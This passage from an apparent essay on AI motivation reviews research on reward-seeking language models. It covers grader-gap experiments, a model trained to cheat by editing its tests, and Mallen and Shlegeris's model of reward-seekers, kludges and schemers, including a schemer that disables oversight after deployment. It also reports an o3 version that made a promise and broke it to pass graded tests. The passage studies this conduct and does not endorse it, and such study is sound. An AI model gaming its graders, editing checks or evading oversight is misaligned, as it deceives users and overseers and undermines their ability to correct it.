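Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average, perhaps because that training had been less effective. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied another version that had learned to cheat by editing the tests for its code. That version's average grader gap for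 list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

In some transcripts, the model's written reasoning openly discusses the grader, but the researchers don't rely on this, because a model can act on a belief or pursue an aim without writing it down. They cite Anthropic's findings, which locate part of this reasoning inside the network. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the activity away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward.

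### Motivations that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motivations training is likely to produce in an AI, by which they mean a set of weights. In their model, a computation inside the network gains influence if the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. They define a motivation as a computation that votes for actions it believes will lead to some outcome X. This definition describes how inputs lead to outputs, and they don't claim that the network contains anything structured like a motivation or a belief.

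They admit that the definition fits any behavior, since X can be whatever action the AI takes in each context. This is the triviality problem, but they see it as an advantage because it lets them describe goals and rote habits in the same terms.

Suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for impressing a reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of agent that could earn the maximum:

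- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something that comes later, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that training will leave its influence intact.
- A kludge has a collection of narrower motives, such as getting faulty tests to pass and flattering the reward model.

A reward-seeker, an agent that wants power and a kludge all behave the same way in training, so they receive the same reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay, explains that the difference still matters after deployment, when an agent that wants power may disable oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies unlike anything it needed in training. Developers could separate some of these agents by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker would accept, but an agent that wanted to keep its influence would refuse,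 because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it.

The results for o3 count against a pure kludge. A model with separate motives for passing tests and for flattery has no reason to change its quotation marks when it learns a grader's preference. The results don't distinguish reward-seekers from schemers, since both would follow the grader. Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest why the grader gap might grow during training. When an agent meets a new kind of task, its narrow motives may not apply, but it may still know what would score well, so training strengthens the more general motive to score well. They add that a kludge might be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward, and that habits from pretraining still shape much of what current models do.

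The follow-up concedes that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of an AI's motivations. A language model does much of its deliberating in text. If this can lead it to adopt a new aim, the weights alone won't show what it will pursue.

### Whether language models have desires

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to wanting something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) hold that a system needs both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act in order to have beliefs and desires. They argue that language models have the representations but that the evidence about dispositions is inconclusive.

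Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could read the state of each square from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Researchers have also edited this activity and found that the model's moves depend on the representation, which is evidence that the probe was not just working out the board from a record of the moves.

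Goldstein and Levinstein reply to several skeptical arguments. One is that words can't refer to anything for a system that has never seen or touched the world. Another is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat plausible sequences of words because prediction is all they learned to do. Othello-GPT counts against a simple version of the parrot argument, since it too learned only to predict and ended up representing a board, although a system can represent a board without wanting to win the game.

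Desire requires more, and how much more depends on the theory. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has the desires that best make sense of its behavior. Representationalists hold that a desire is an internal state with a particular role in producing action. Goldstein and Levinstein think that on either view the important question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find the behavior of language models in games suggestive but not decisive.

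The later experiments give mixed evidence of goal-directedness. GPT-OSS-20B moved toward its goal equally well on rotated grids, but it also went off course to pursue useless keys. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that cared about gaming its reward when coding but behaved well in conversation. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of input, not of the model in general. An interpretationist could ascribe a desire that is active only in some settings, as with a person who is competitive only at work. But if every setting requires a separate desire, ascribing those desires explains no more than listing the behaviors would.

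By Butlin's account of agency, reinforcement learning could turn a language model into an agent even if learning to predict existing text could not. While a network learns to predict existing text, its guess about one token doesn't affect which token comes next, just as AlexNet's label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it is given next. During reinforcement learning, each token the model generates becomes part of the input for later ones and can help to earn a reward at the end.

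### Acting on what the user wants

Language models are also the first networks considered here that could meet Christiano's definition of alignment read de dicto, which requires acting on a hypothesis about what the operator wants. Unlike the maze mouse, a language model receives requests from an operator. It may represent what the operator wants, or it may have only a large stock of responses that usually match what the operator wants.

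A model that gives a short answer when asked for one may be serving the person's wishes, or it may have learned that such requests go with short answers. Ordinary helpfulness can't settle which. A better test would change the model's belief about what the user wants, without changing the request, and see whether its behavior follows. Højmark and colleagues' comparison of users with the invented European law comes close. On coding style, o3 gave users' preferences only slightly more weight than those attributed to the invented law. The measure is relative, so both could have influenced o3 a lot or hardly at all.

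Another example shows that representing a user's wish isn't enough to count as trying to fulfill it. Someone asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model considered both in its reasoning and answered 4. Behavior that favors the user can also mislead about what a model is trying to do. In a different transcript, a model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that.

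A model that games its tests could be aligned but mistaken. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that when an aligned AI earns less reward for refusing to hard-code an answer, training might make it believe that its developers want hard-coded answers, rather than make it want to hard-code them. As with the apples and oranges, the way to find out is to convince the AI that the developers don't want this and see whether it stops.

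In one transcript of the promise test, however, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its score would depend on the code passing its tests, made the promise and broke it. It had a hypothesis about what its developers wanted but acted on one about what the grader wanted. These versions had no safety training, so the result doesn't describe o3 as OpenAI released it. But if trying to do what someone wants consists in acting on a representation of their wishes, the late version was trying to do what the grader wanted.
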